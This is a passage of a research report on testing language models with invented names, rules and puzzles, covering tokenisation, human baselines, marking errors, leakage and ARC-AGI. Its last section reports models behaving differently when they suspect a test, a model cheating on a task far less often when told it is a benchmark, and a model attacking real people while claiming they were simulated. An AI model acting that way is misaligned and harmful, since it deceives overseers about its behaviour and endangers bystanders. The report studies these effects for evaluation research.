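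There is some evidence of the reversal curse in larger models. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not know what GPT-4 had trained on. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. On this view, more training data helps with famous people, whose facts appear in both orders, but does not fix the underlying weakness.

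Allen-Zhu's 2026 study offers more general support for small experiments. Tests on artificial data with models under 100 million weights had predicted which network designs would work better, and the predictions largely held in models of up to 8 billion weights trained on a trillion or more tokens of web text. This support is only indirect, because the study did not test memory for invented facts.

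Fine-tuning differs from pretraining in ways that could change the results. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people quickly damaged what a model had stored about earlier ones, so a failure after fine-tuning may partly reflect this damage. Training on confident documents about imaginary things may also blur a model's sense of what is real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures this by asking whether something is real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

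p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

It then subtracts the average p for fictional things from the average for real things of the same type. The score is 1 for a model that always tells them apart and 0 for one that cannot. Researchers could measure this before and after any of the experiments above to see how much the training had disturbed the model.

The proportion of invented text in the training data matters too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 5% and leave open whether their documents would have any noticeable effect at 0.0005%, a more realistic share for pretraining.

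Findings about which conditions help, such as varied wording and seeing a fact in both orders, seem likely to carry over because they appear in models of several sizes and under both kinds of training. Claims that models cannot do something are less safe to generalize. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that the difficulty of reasoning from stored facts without a chain of thought might be inherent to generative language models and hard to overcome with scale. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions counts against a strong version of that claim. None of the models in Allen-Zhu's 2026 study reliably beat guessing on a simple two-hop question with all the facts in the prompt, but the far larger models in *ImplicitHop* scored at least 94% on a comparable task. Those larger models had also received more kinds of training, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

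## Could something other than unfamiliarity cause the drop?

A model that had memorised nothing could still show a familiarity gap. A made-up word is encoded differently from a common one, a changed rule can make a problem longer, strange content can make any reasoner do worse, and answers can be marked incorrectly. A lower score on invented material therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had been relying on something it saw in training.

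### How a model reads a made-up word

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenisers build their stock of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?* This method starts from single bytes, which in English means single letters, and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in several pieces.

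*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that "terminal" can be a single token, but the model Gemma 4 31B receives "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared". It also compares words from a large English word list with random strings of the same lengths. The words averaged 3.169 characters per token and the random strings 1.892, so a ten-letter word takes about three tokens and a ten-letter random string about five.

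This difference could lower scores by itself. A model has been trained on "terminal" as a unit in many contexts, but it has to assemble a nonce word from pieces that mostly occur in other words. It also has to get more tokens right each time it writes the nonce word.

*SyntaxBench* looked for such an effect in spelling tasks, such as counting letters, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string in a list. Larni and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights and made 197 comparisons between English and random text. Only 25 showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier, probably because they are split into smaller pieces, which hide fewer letters from the model. Gemma 4 31B, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10, and 14 in "verisimilarly", which has 13. Tokenisation can therefore either create or hide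 a gap between familiar and unfamiliar text.

Their other evidence for this explanation is weaker. Without a chain of thought, the models counted the letters correctly in 97.7% of the one-token English words but only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. But words with more tokens are also longer, and the letters in longer words are harder to count however the words are split. The benefit of small pieces may also be limited to spelling tasks, since working out whether a Zibber is made of titanium doesn't require counting the letters in "Zibber".

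### The same text, split differently

A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split. Zheng and colleagues did this with three small models on 20 benchmarks. They split the prompts either at random, into smaller pieces than usual, or into single characters. These are the average shares of the normal score that each model kept:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
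|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The random split lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 87.3% to 81.2%, although the text itself was unchanged. That 6.1-point drop is nearly as large as the 6.5 to 8.1 points that models lost on MemoReason's reasoning questions. The comparison overstates the role of tokenisation in MemoReason, because Zheng and colleagues split the whole question differently, whereas invented names affect only some of the words. But tokenisation could still explain part of a gap of a few points in a small model.

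Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way sometimes improved accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B got 36.5% of ten-digit additions and subtractions right with its normal tokeniser, which groups digits from the left, so that a million becomes "100", "000" and "0". When the researchers grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, its accuracy rose to 70.2%. Replacing a number with a longer one may therefore change how the digits line up in the model's input as well as the difficulty of the calculation.

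The models' tolerance of odd splits came mainly from the stage of training that teaches them to follow instructions. Before that stage, they answered character-by-character prompts with garbled text such as "haviin". Tokenisation is therefore a more serious concern when testing models that have had only their initial training.

The tokenisation problem is also more serious outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages. On average, random splits lowered scores by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces.

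These results are relevant to LingOly-TOO, whose respelled olympiad puzzles use unfamiliar letter sequences throughout. Khouja and colleagues tested the effect of tokenisation on one model, Aya-23-35B, by putting a dash between all the letters of the puzzle language or by making each letter a separate token. They reasoned that if bad splits had caused the low scores on respelled puzzles, a uniform split should raise those scores.

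| Split | Original spelling | Obfuscated | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.087 | 0.050 | 43% |
| Dashes between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 | 12% |
| One token per letter | 0.053 | 0.035 | 34% |

Scores on the respelled puzzles did not rise, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. But the gap between the two spellings shrank, especially with dashes, because the model lost its advantage on the original spelling. We would expect this if familiar tokens provided part of that advantage, but the scores are too close to zero to show whether they did. With forced splitting, the scoring program also failed to process about 290 of 10,765 answers, up from 32, which is enough to affect scores this low.

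Tokenisation and familiarity are hard to separate because a word gets its own token by being common. A better experiment would test real and invented names, each in its usual tokens and again split into small pieces. If a model does as badly with "Vancouver" in five pieces as with the invented "Metronis" in five pieces, the splitting explains the gap. If it still does well with "Vancouver", something it learned about the real city is probably helping.

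Existing results suggest that splitting names into more tokens does little harm to capable models. In SynthWorlds, the source of "Metronis", models that had all the necessary documents did better with invented names than with real ones. Invented names probably take more tokens than famous real ones, so any harm from the extra tokens was smaller than the benefit of not being distracted by real-world knowledge.

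### When a new rule adds work

A changed rule can make a problem harder for any solver. Wu and colleagues tried to keep their default and counterfactual versions equally hard, but they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. For example, base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and answers in base 9 are longer on average.

The problem is clearest in one of their music tasks, which asks for a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. In the key of C, "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" begins C C G G A A G. A model might store the tune as positions in the scale, 1 1 5 5 6 6 5. To find the tune's fifth note in the key of G, it would then only need the sixth note of the G scale, which is E. But if it stores the tune as letters, it must recall the A, work out that A is the sixth note in C, and then find the sixth note in G. For a model that transposes this way, as musicians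 often do, the altered task contains the whole original task plus an extra step.

A tester can measure the extra step separately. If a model recalls 90% of notes in the usual key and correctly transposes 80% of the notes it is given, it should get about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% right in the new key, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. The extra step could explain a score near 72%, but not one of 40%. Webb and colleagues took a related approach with the shuffled alphabets by letting GPT-4 use code to do the counting.

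Wu and colleagues reply that a model's reliance on the longer method may itself show that the model depends on the usual key. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker finding than an inability to transpose, because such a model can do the task in any key and only lacks an efficient way to store the tune.

Another remedy is to write out a solution to each problem and pair problems whose solutions have the same number and kinds of steps. In base 9, 27 + 62 carries twice and comes to 100. The same sum in base 10 doesn't carry, so a fairer partner is 38 + 62, which also carries twice and comes to 100. In planning, the tester can match problems by the length of the shortest plan.

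However, a solver may not follow the steps counted in the written problem, as *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows. Most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, without going through objects of intermediate size. But if they learn only that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they have to link the statements to compare Leo with Zoe.

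Russin and colleagues asked people and language models to compare items from familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and from new orderings stated in the prompt. Models were usually more accurate on familiar orderings when the two items were further apart, but less accurate on new ones, because the comparison needed more links. This reversal appeared in 15 of 18 models and in a group of 40 people. In 18 of 19 models, the new orderings also required more reasoning tokens, and the number grew with the distance between the items.

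A familiar problem can take less work than an unfamiliar one with the same logical structure, because the solver already knows the results of some steps. As with the longer sums in base 9, a gap between the two that widens as the number of steps grows does not show that the solver was reciting.

Russin and colleagues also found that the two ways of answering depend on different parts of a model. In Qwen3-32B, they erased the direction in its representations that encodes a familiar ordering, US states by population. Accuracy on direct questions about the states fell, but the model could still reason step by step from the prompt. Disabling 32 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) had roughly the opposite effect. A model can therefore have a working general procedure that it rarely needs for familiar questions.

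### People also do worse with strange content

Some problems are harder simply because their content is odd. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. Many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. It doesn't follow, because the essay writers might all be non-students. Far fewer people make the same mistake when the invalid conclusion is that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect.

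In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and to language models including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Each kind had versions with familiar content, unbelievable or arbitrary content, and nonsense words. On simple comparisons of size, content had no significant effect on people's or models' accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, people and all the models did better when the correct answer agreed with common beliefs.

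The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver has to choose the cards that could prove the rule false, which are D and 7. Earlier studies found that people do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is about the legal drinking age. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models generally did better than people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

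Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied these habits from human writing. Alternatively, people and models may both have adapted to encountering mostly believable situations. Under either explanation, a drop on strange content is not specific to models.

An unbelievable premise can lead the solver to a wrong answer, while a nonsense word neither helps nor interferes. Some of the models did better on the card task with nonsense nouns than with ordinary words in arbitrary rules. A test that uses only unbelievable premises may therefore measure a model's resistance to belief bias more than its ability to handle unfamiliar material.

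Stronger models are less affected by whether an argument is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Scores on believable and unbelievable versions differed by under 2 points for the best models and by as much as 46.9 points for weaker ones. More reasoning also helps. When Russin and colleagues gave models orderings that reversed the real ones, accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject.

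Small changes of wording can also cause errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led people and models to make similar errors. A model's failure after a small change is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a weakness specific to models.

Comparing models with people on the same items helps identify such effects, as it did with the altered riddles, where people improved and the models got worse.

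### A trial with 172 people

Khouja and colleagues tested people to measure how much strange spelling lowers scores. They recruited 172 monolingual English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree. Half received an olympiad puzzle in its original spelling, and half received an obfuscated version. Each participant had 30 to 45 minutes for one of six puzzles, which were among the easiest in the collection and designed for 10- to 14-year-olds. Participants almost certainly didn't know the languages, such as Warlpiri, Kabyle and Amele, so prior knowledge of them could hardly explain lower scores on the obfuscated versions.

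The average score fell from 21.7% to 16.0%, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. On the same six problems, reasoning models lost 5.8 points. For all the models together, the paper reports two different results:

| Group | Original (%) | Obfuscated (%) | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.7 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 26% |
| All models, main text | 45 | 37 | 8.6 | 19% |
| All models, appendix | 27.8 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 46% |

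The models lost more points than people in both cases, but they lost a smaller share of their score according to the figures in the main text. So it is unclear whether the average model was more sensitive to the spelling than people.

The human result is also uncertain. One statistical test gave a p-value of 0.041 and another 0.059, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. The standard error in the second test was about 3 points, so the true drop could be from roughly zero to 12 points. Only half the participants scored above random guessing, and people did slightly better on the obfuscated versions of two of the six puzzles.

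### What an equal drop would mean

One way to use a human baseline is to subtract the human drop from the model's:

excess drop = (model's default score − its invented score) − (people's default score − their invented score)

For reasoning models this gives 5.8 − 5.7 = 0.1 points, and for all models 2.9 or 7.1, depending on which figures are right. Because the excess for reasoning models is near zero, the odd spelling alone could account for their drop, so these six puzzles provide no evidence that the models relied on knowledge of the languages. But the human figure is uncertain enough that an excess of several points would also fit the data.

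People and models can lose the same number of points for different reasons. Khouja and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into the obfuscated puzzles because they looked harder. Participants did spend somewhat less time on them, though the difference was not quite significant. A model's score might drop by the same amount because of its tokeniser, or because it lost a little knowledge of the language. People and models also started from different scores, and people who already score close to chance have few points to lose.

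The result also doesn't carry over to well-known languages. The six puzzles are mostly about languages with little online text, which a model knows little about to begin with. The drops on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles were about five times the largest drop that odd spelling could plausibly have caused in the human trial, so knowledge of the language or memory of the published puzzle is a much better explanation for those two.

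Wu and colleagues expect that people do worse with new rules in a hurry but can adapt given enough time. Results from the card task fit this only partly, since the slowest participants beat chance only on realistic rules. Wu and colleagues also point out that imitating people need not be the goal for language models. Comparing models with people helps explain the drop, but it matters much less for deciding whether to rely on a model. Someone who wants a model to read documents full of unfamiliar names needs to know how many more errors it will make, whether or not a person would make them too.

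### Errors in marking

Changing the marking rule can shift scores by more than many of the gaps between familiar and unfamiliar material. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports average accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, of 41.8% under a strict exact-match rule and 49.3% under a rule that looked at the content of the answer. The marking rule also affected how models compared with each other. When the researchers changed how they obtained answers without a chain of thought, 142 of 406 pairs of models swapped places under the strict rule and 84 did under the looser one.

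A strict scoring rule distorts the familiarity gap only if it rejects more good answers in one version than in the other. It could easily reject more in the invented version, where a model might misspell an invented name while identifying the right person, comment on an odd term and so break the required format, or use an action's ordinary name, as in the renamed planning problems.

Missing answers can also cause a drop. In LingOly-TOO, o3-mini at low effort gave no answer to 1,208 of 6,995 questions because it ran out of tokens, and each blank counted as wrong. GPT-5 left 225 blank. If obfuscated puzzles take more tokens to solve, they will have more blanks, so testers should report the number of blanks separately for each version.

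Many studies use another language model as the judge. Suppose the judge mislabels a share e of all answers, whether they are right or wrong. A model with true accuracy p then appears to score

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

so the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true one. With an error rate of 12%, a true gap of 10 points looks like 7.6. Equal errors on both versions therefore make the gap look smaller.

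Unequal judging errors can create a gap in scores even when a model does equally well on both versions. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly in each, and the judge's only mistakes are rejecting 2% of the correct answers about real things and 10% of those about invented ones. The scores will be 88.2% and 81.0%. Such a bias is plausible because the judge is also a language model and may have trouble with unfamiliar material too. When Khouja and colleagues tried having language models check the reasoning behind puzzle answers, the judges both missed wrong steps and objected to correct ones.

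On yes-or-no questions, a model's bias toward one answer can also distort the comparison. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.5-2B recognised only 43% of English palindromes but correctly rejected 96.5% of other words. Its average of about 70% doesn't reveal its strong tendency to say "no". If "no" were the right answer more often in the invented version than in the familiar one, such a model would seem to do better on unfamiliar material.

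### Too few problems and unpaired comparisons

Versions of one template are not independent evidence, as Długosz and colleagues recognised when they reanalysed *GSM-Symbolic*. A formula shows how much this matters. If every template has m versions, and results on two versions of the same template have a correlation of ρ, then N items are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, the 5,000 items of *GSM-Symbolic* would be worth only about 196.

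*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 variants. It kept only variants that passed a validity check and labelled each by how much the problem had actually changed, rather than how much change the researchers had requested. These steps help guard against faulty items, but the test still depends on 100 original problems.

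LingOly-TOO has a similar limitation. Khouja and colleagues built 500 versions of their benchmark, each containing all 82 problems in a random mix of spellings. Scores were nearly always higher on the original spelling than on these versions, which is good evidence that these problems were easier for the models in that spelling. The comparison doesn't show how much the gap would vary with a different set of 82 problems.

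Unpaired comparisons waste information in another way. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both a real and an invented version:

| | Invented version right | Invented version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real version right | 150 | 22 |
| Real version wrong | 8 | 20 |

The scores are 86% and 79%. A standard unpaired test treats these as results on two unrelated sets of questions and gives a value of about 3.4, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. McNemar's test uses only the 30 questions on which the two results differ:

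(|22 − 8| − 1)² / (22 + 8) = 5.6

Pairing the two versions of each question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others in both. Larni and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare models on the same items, but not to compare words with random strings, because those were independent samples.

They also corrected for making 197 comparisons, about 10 of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if words and random strings were equally easy. They divided the threshold by 197, so the 25 differences they found are unlikely to be flukes. If a study tries many models and tasks and reports only the largest gap, readers can't tell whether that gap is a fluke.

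### The controls a sound study needs

Each of these controls tests a particular rival explanation:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The tokeniser splits invented words badly | Match real and invented names by number of tokens, and also test the real names in small pieces | Real names in pieces do as badly as invented ones |
| The new version needs more steps | Pair problems by the number and kind of steps, and test any added step separately | The gap disappears, or the added step accounts for it |
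| The model ran out of tokens | Set a generous limit and report unfinished answers for each version | The gap shrinks as the limit rises |
| The model missed the new rule | Include a comprehension check | The model fails the check |
| The content is strange to anyone | Test nonsense content as well as unbelievable content, and give the same items to people | People lose about as much as the model |
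| The marking is harsher on one version | Have people mark a sample from each version, and try a second marking rule | The gap changes with the marker or the rule |
| The model favours "yes" or "no" | Balance the correct answers in each version and report accuracy for each answer | The gap appears for only one of the two answers |
| The difference is due to chance | Use many independent problems, a paired test and a correction for multiple comparisons | The margin of error includes zero |

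Some of these checks take little work. A paired test and a count of unfinished answers need no new data, and anyone with access to an open model's tokeniser can test the model on real names split into pieces. The human comparison takes the most work, but Khouja and colleagues' base payments to 172 participants totalled only about £1,300. A more informative trial would need people who score well above chance, and probably more than six problems.

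## How long does invented material stay new?

The controls above assume that the invented material is new to the model. It can stop being new in three ways. The test items can leak into training data. Even if the items stay secret, models can get so much practice on the same type of puzzle that a new one is largely familiar. Or a model can recognise that it is probably being tested and change its behaviour. Each of these needs a separate remedy.

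### Checking that a made-up thing does not exist

Some invented material is never new, because the made-up name already belongs to something. To catch such names, Jung and Gonen searched for each of their 109,573 candidate concepts in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. They searched for exact matches in four capitalization patterns and discarded any candidate they found. This removed 31,001 candidates (28.3%), of which 5,549 occurred more than 1,000 times. Recombining pieces of real names evidently produces existing phrases quite often, so a tester who skipped the search would probably mark some correct answers as confabulations.

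An exact search can miss a concept that appears only in other documents or under a slightly different name. Dolma's text also ends in 2023, so it lacks anything named since. Jung and Gonen estimated how often such misses happened in a sample of 2,260 concepts that had passed the search. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Google Search, classified 104 of them (4.6%) as existing. Jung and Gonen also searched Dolma for other ways of writing each concept, suggested by Gemini, and found at least one variant for 156 concepts (6.9%). This second figure is probably too high, because in 13 of the 42 flagged concepts they inspected, the variant meant something else. But it also leaves out any variants Gemini didn't suggest. In both checks, removing the flagged concepts changed every model's error rates by less than 2 points.

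A method that ecologists use to predict how many unseen species remain also gives a rough estimate of what a larger collection would turn up. Of the rejected candidates, 3,402 occurred exactly once in Dolma and 1,895 exactly twice. If occurrences were scattered independently, a second collection of the same size should contain between 3,402 − 1,895 = 1,507 and 3,402 of the 78,572 candidates missing from the first (1.9% to 4.3%). Web pages contain text copied from one another, so occurrences are not independent, but the estimate suggests that the search missed only a small share.

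Whether a thing exists is a separate question from whether a model has read about it. Searching Dolma is a good way to check what OLMo-7B has read, because that model's initial training used the same version of Dolma. For a Gemini model, whose training data is not public, absence from Dolma is only indirect evidence that the model hasn't read about something.

### How test items leak

An invented item starts to lose its novelty when someone publishes it. Jung and Gonen's paper uses "entermolecule chemistry" as an example of a term that doesn't exist. A model trained on the paper could learn to reject that term without getting any better at rejecting others, and a chatbot with web search could find the paper. In a test of whether models reject invented terms, either would make a model look more careful than it is.

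MuSiQue, a set of questions released in 2021, shows how a test can weaken while researchers are still using it. Each question requires facts from several documents, and MuSiQue's creators intended models to need those documents to answer. Gu and colleagues point out that newer models such as Llama-3.3-70B score over 26 out of 100 without any documents. The questions may have leaked, but models could also have learned the facts from other pages, because MuSiQue asks about real things. GPT-5-mini must have done this to score above 20 without documents on the newly written real-world questions in SynthWorlds.

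ToolQA, a benchmark from 2023, was meant to separate what a model knows from what it has to look up. It included school mathematics problems that ChatGPT got wrong at the time. According to Gu and colleagues, later work found that newer models may have memorised many of the answers.

Testers have three main defences against leaks.

**Private sets.** The tester never publishes the questions. This works best when the model runs on the tester's own computers without an internet connection. To test a commercial model, the tester usually has to send the questions to the company's servers and trust the company not to train on them. Secrecy doesn't stop people from tuning a system to the hidden questions by submitting many versions and keeping whichever scores best. It also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

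Testers can regenerate a test by keeping the recipe and making new items each time. *GSM-Symbolic* does this by drawing new names and numbers for its templates. Gu and colleagues can easily build another world by choosing new names or starting from a different part of Wikidata. Old answers are then useless, but the structure may still be familiar. A model trained on many versions of a template can learn its solution steps, so new numbers test little more than arithmetic. Anyone who has the software that refreshes the test can also use it to produce unlimited practice material.

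**Marker strings.** The tester puts a long random string, often called a canary, in every file of the benchmark so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. Testers can also check whether a model can complete the string. If it can, that is strong evidence that it trained on a marked file. But filtering is voluntary, and people who copy or translate a question into a forum post usually leave the string out. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the questions, because the string may not have appeared often enough in the training data for the model to memorise it.

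### ARC-AGI and practice on a type of puzzle

None of these defences stops a developer from training on similar items. Once a kind of puzzle is public, a developer can write a program that produces thousands more like it. A model can also get practice that nobody intended. For example, GPT-4 added more accurately in number bases that programmers often use than in other bases.

The best-known case is ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. The rule might be that every blue shape falls until it lands on a red line. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one does not solve the next.

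But the rules share many ideas, and a model can learn those through practice. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles but not the answers it was tested on. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Its whole score came from practice on this one type of puzzle. Vakde notes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The same approach reached only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

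Stronger systems have since solved most of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on its private set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The contest's winning systems can run offline. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the separate public leaderboard.

Some of the leading systems do much more than apply practised patterns. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write and test programs that might transform the grids, and another step revises the candidate answers. A program that reproduces every worked example is good evidence that the system has found the rule, wherever the idea for the program came from. The project still relied partly on practice, since one of the two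 final entries on each track used weights trained by reinforcement learning.

### The newest version

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, changes the type of task to turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

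The newest models do very well if the software around them preserves their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard set-up keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write for itself. These are the best reported scores in percent:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
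| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |

The test therefore stayed difficult for about six months, at least for models with the more helpful set-up. The first row comes from ARC Prize's semi-private games, which it uses to test commercial models but does not publish. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. The model seems to have worked out the rules as it played, although this doesn't show how it learned to do so.

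The test set-up caused some of the low scores that had seemed to show how badly earlier models cope with a new type of task. A model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning will do badly on an unfamiliar game even if it is good at learning rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed its history when that grew too long. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Both companies were promoting their own products, but ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show the same pattern.

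The ARC Prize team now regards ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated, according to Faisal. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

### Does practice defeat the test?

One view is that training on a type of puzzle defeats the purpose of inventing it. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A score measures the final skill but not how much practice it took. If one system solves 90% of the puzzles after seeing 50 examples and another does so after seeing a million, they get the same score, although the first is much better at learning. Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3 helps only partly, because the count starts when the game does and so excludes any similar games in the model's training data, as well as the human players' earlier experience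 of video games.

The other view is that practice is a legitimate way to learn. Students prepare for linguistics olympiads by working through past puzzles, and people still regard their medals as earned. The puzzles in a private set have rules that the solver has not seen, so a system that solves 91% of them must do more than repeat stored answers.

Each view seems right about a different claim. The 91.25% result is good evidence that a system can solve new grid puzzles, and someone who needs grid puzzles solved has no reason to care how the system learned. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would do on a kind of task nobody has practised, which is what many people want a novelty test to predict.

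Testing how far the practised skill transfers would settle the matter. A developer could train one copy of a model on thousands of generated grid puzzles, then compare it with a copy that hadn't seen them, using both grid puzzles and an unrelated kind of invented problem. If the practice helped only with grids, the first view would be right about that model, but if it also helped with the unrelated problems, the model would have learned something more general. Outsiders can't run this experiment on commercial models, and developers disclose little about their training data. Comparing scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 isn't a clean substitute, because the set-up affected the scores too much.

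### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's answer or chain of thought, or only in its internal representations. A completely new item can still look like a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, identified several planning domains even though their vocabulary had been replaced with random strings.

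For some of the tests in this report, it matters little whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model trying to solve a base-9 sum still has to add correctly, even if it suspects a test. Recognition matters more when a test measures what a model chooses to do. A model that suspects a trick may question an imaginary drug that it would have explained to an ordinary user, which would make its measured confabulation rate too low.

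Suspicion of being tested is now very common in safety tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and the 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If it had the thought in 90% of real tasks, the thought would be only 0.96 / 0.90 = 1.07 times as likely in a test, and would barely distinguish tests from real tasks. If it had the thought in 5% of real tasks, the thought would be about 19 times as likely in a test.

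False alarms can be dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's stated suspicion that a situation is simulated is therefore an unreliable guide to what it has recognised, and may partly be an excuse.

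A stricter measure gives a lower figure for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which the model's internal awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice it made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

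A small experiment with the related Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that the model could complete by cheating and added one line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. Because the prompt told the model about the test, the experiment also doesn't show whether the model would have noticed by itself.

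There is very little direct evidence on whether invented names or odd scenarios make a model more likely to identify a task as a possible test. The closest is a remark in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a second-hand summary, that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. A carelessly invented document could contain such inconsistencies, so there is reason to keep totals and dates consistent, as MemoReason does. The remark doesn't cover unfamiliar names in otherwise coherent documents.

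Some invented names look odd to people. Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate invented and rare real concepts from 1 to 5. They found no significant difference for technical terms, but the invented festivals, battles and other entities seemed significantly less specific than real ones, averaging 2.64 against 3.62. Their method produces names such as "Octave of Florian" and "Ava Tropical depression". If people can sense the difference, a model might too, though the comparison included only 12 real entities, and Jung and Gonen did not ask the raters whether the names looked like part of a test.

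A tester could check this directly with a simple experiment, writing the same task in three versions, with real names, ordinary-sounding invented names and conspicuously strange ones, and counting how often the model mentions a test in each. Running each version with and without an explicit statement that the task is a test would show whether any extra suspicion also changes the answers. The tester could replace strange names with more ordinary ones, but those are more likely to belong to something real, so the tester would have to search for existing uses more carefully.

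## What can invented stimuli reveal about dangerous capabilities?

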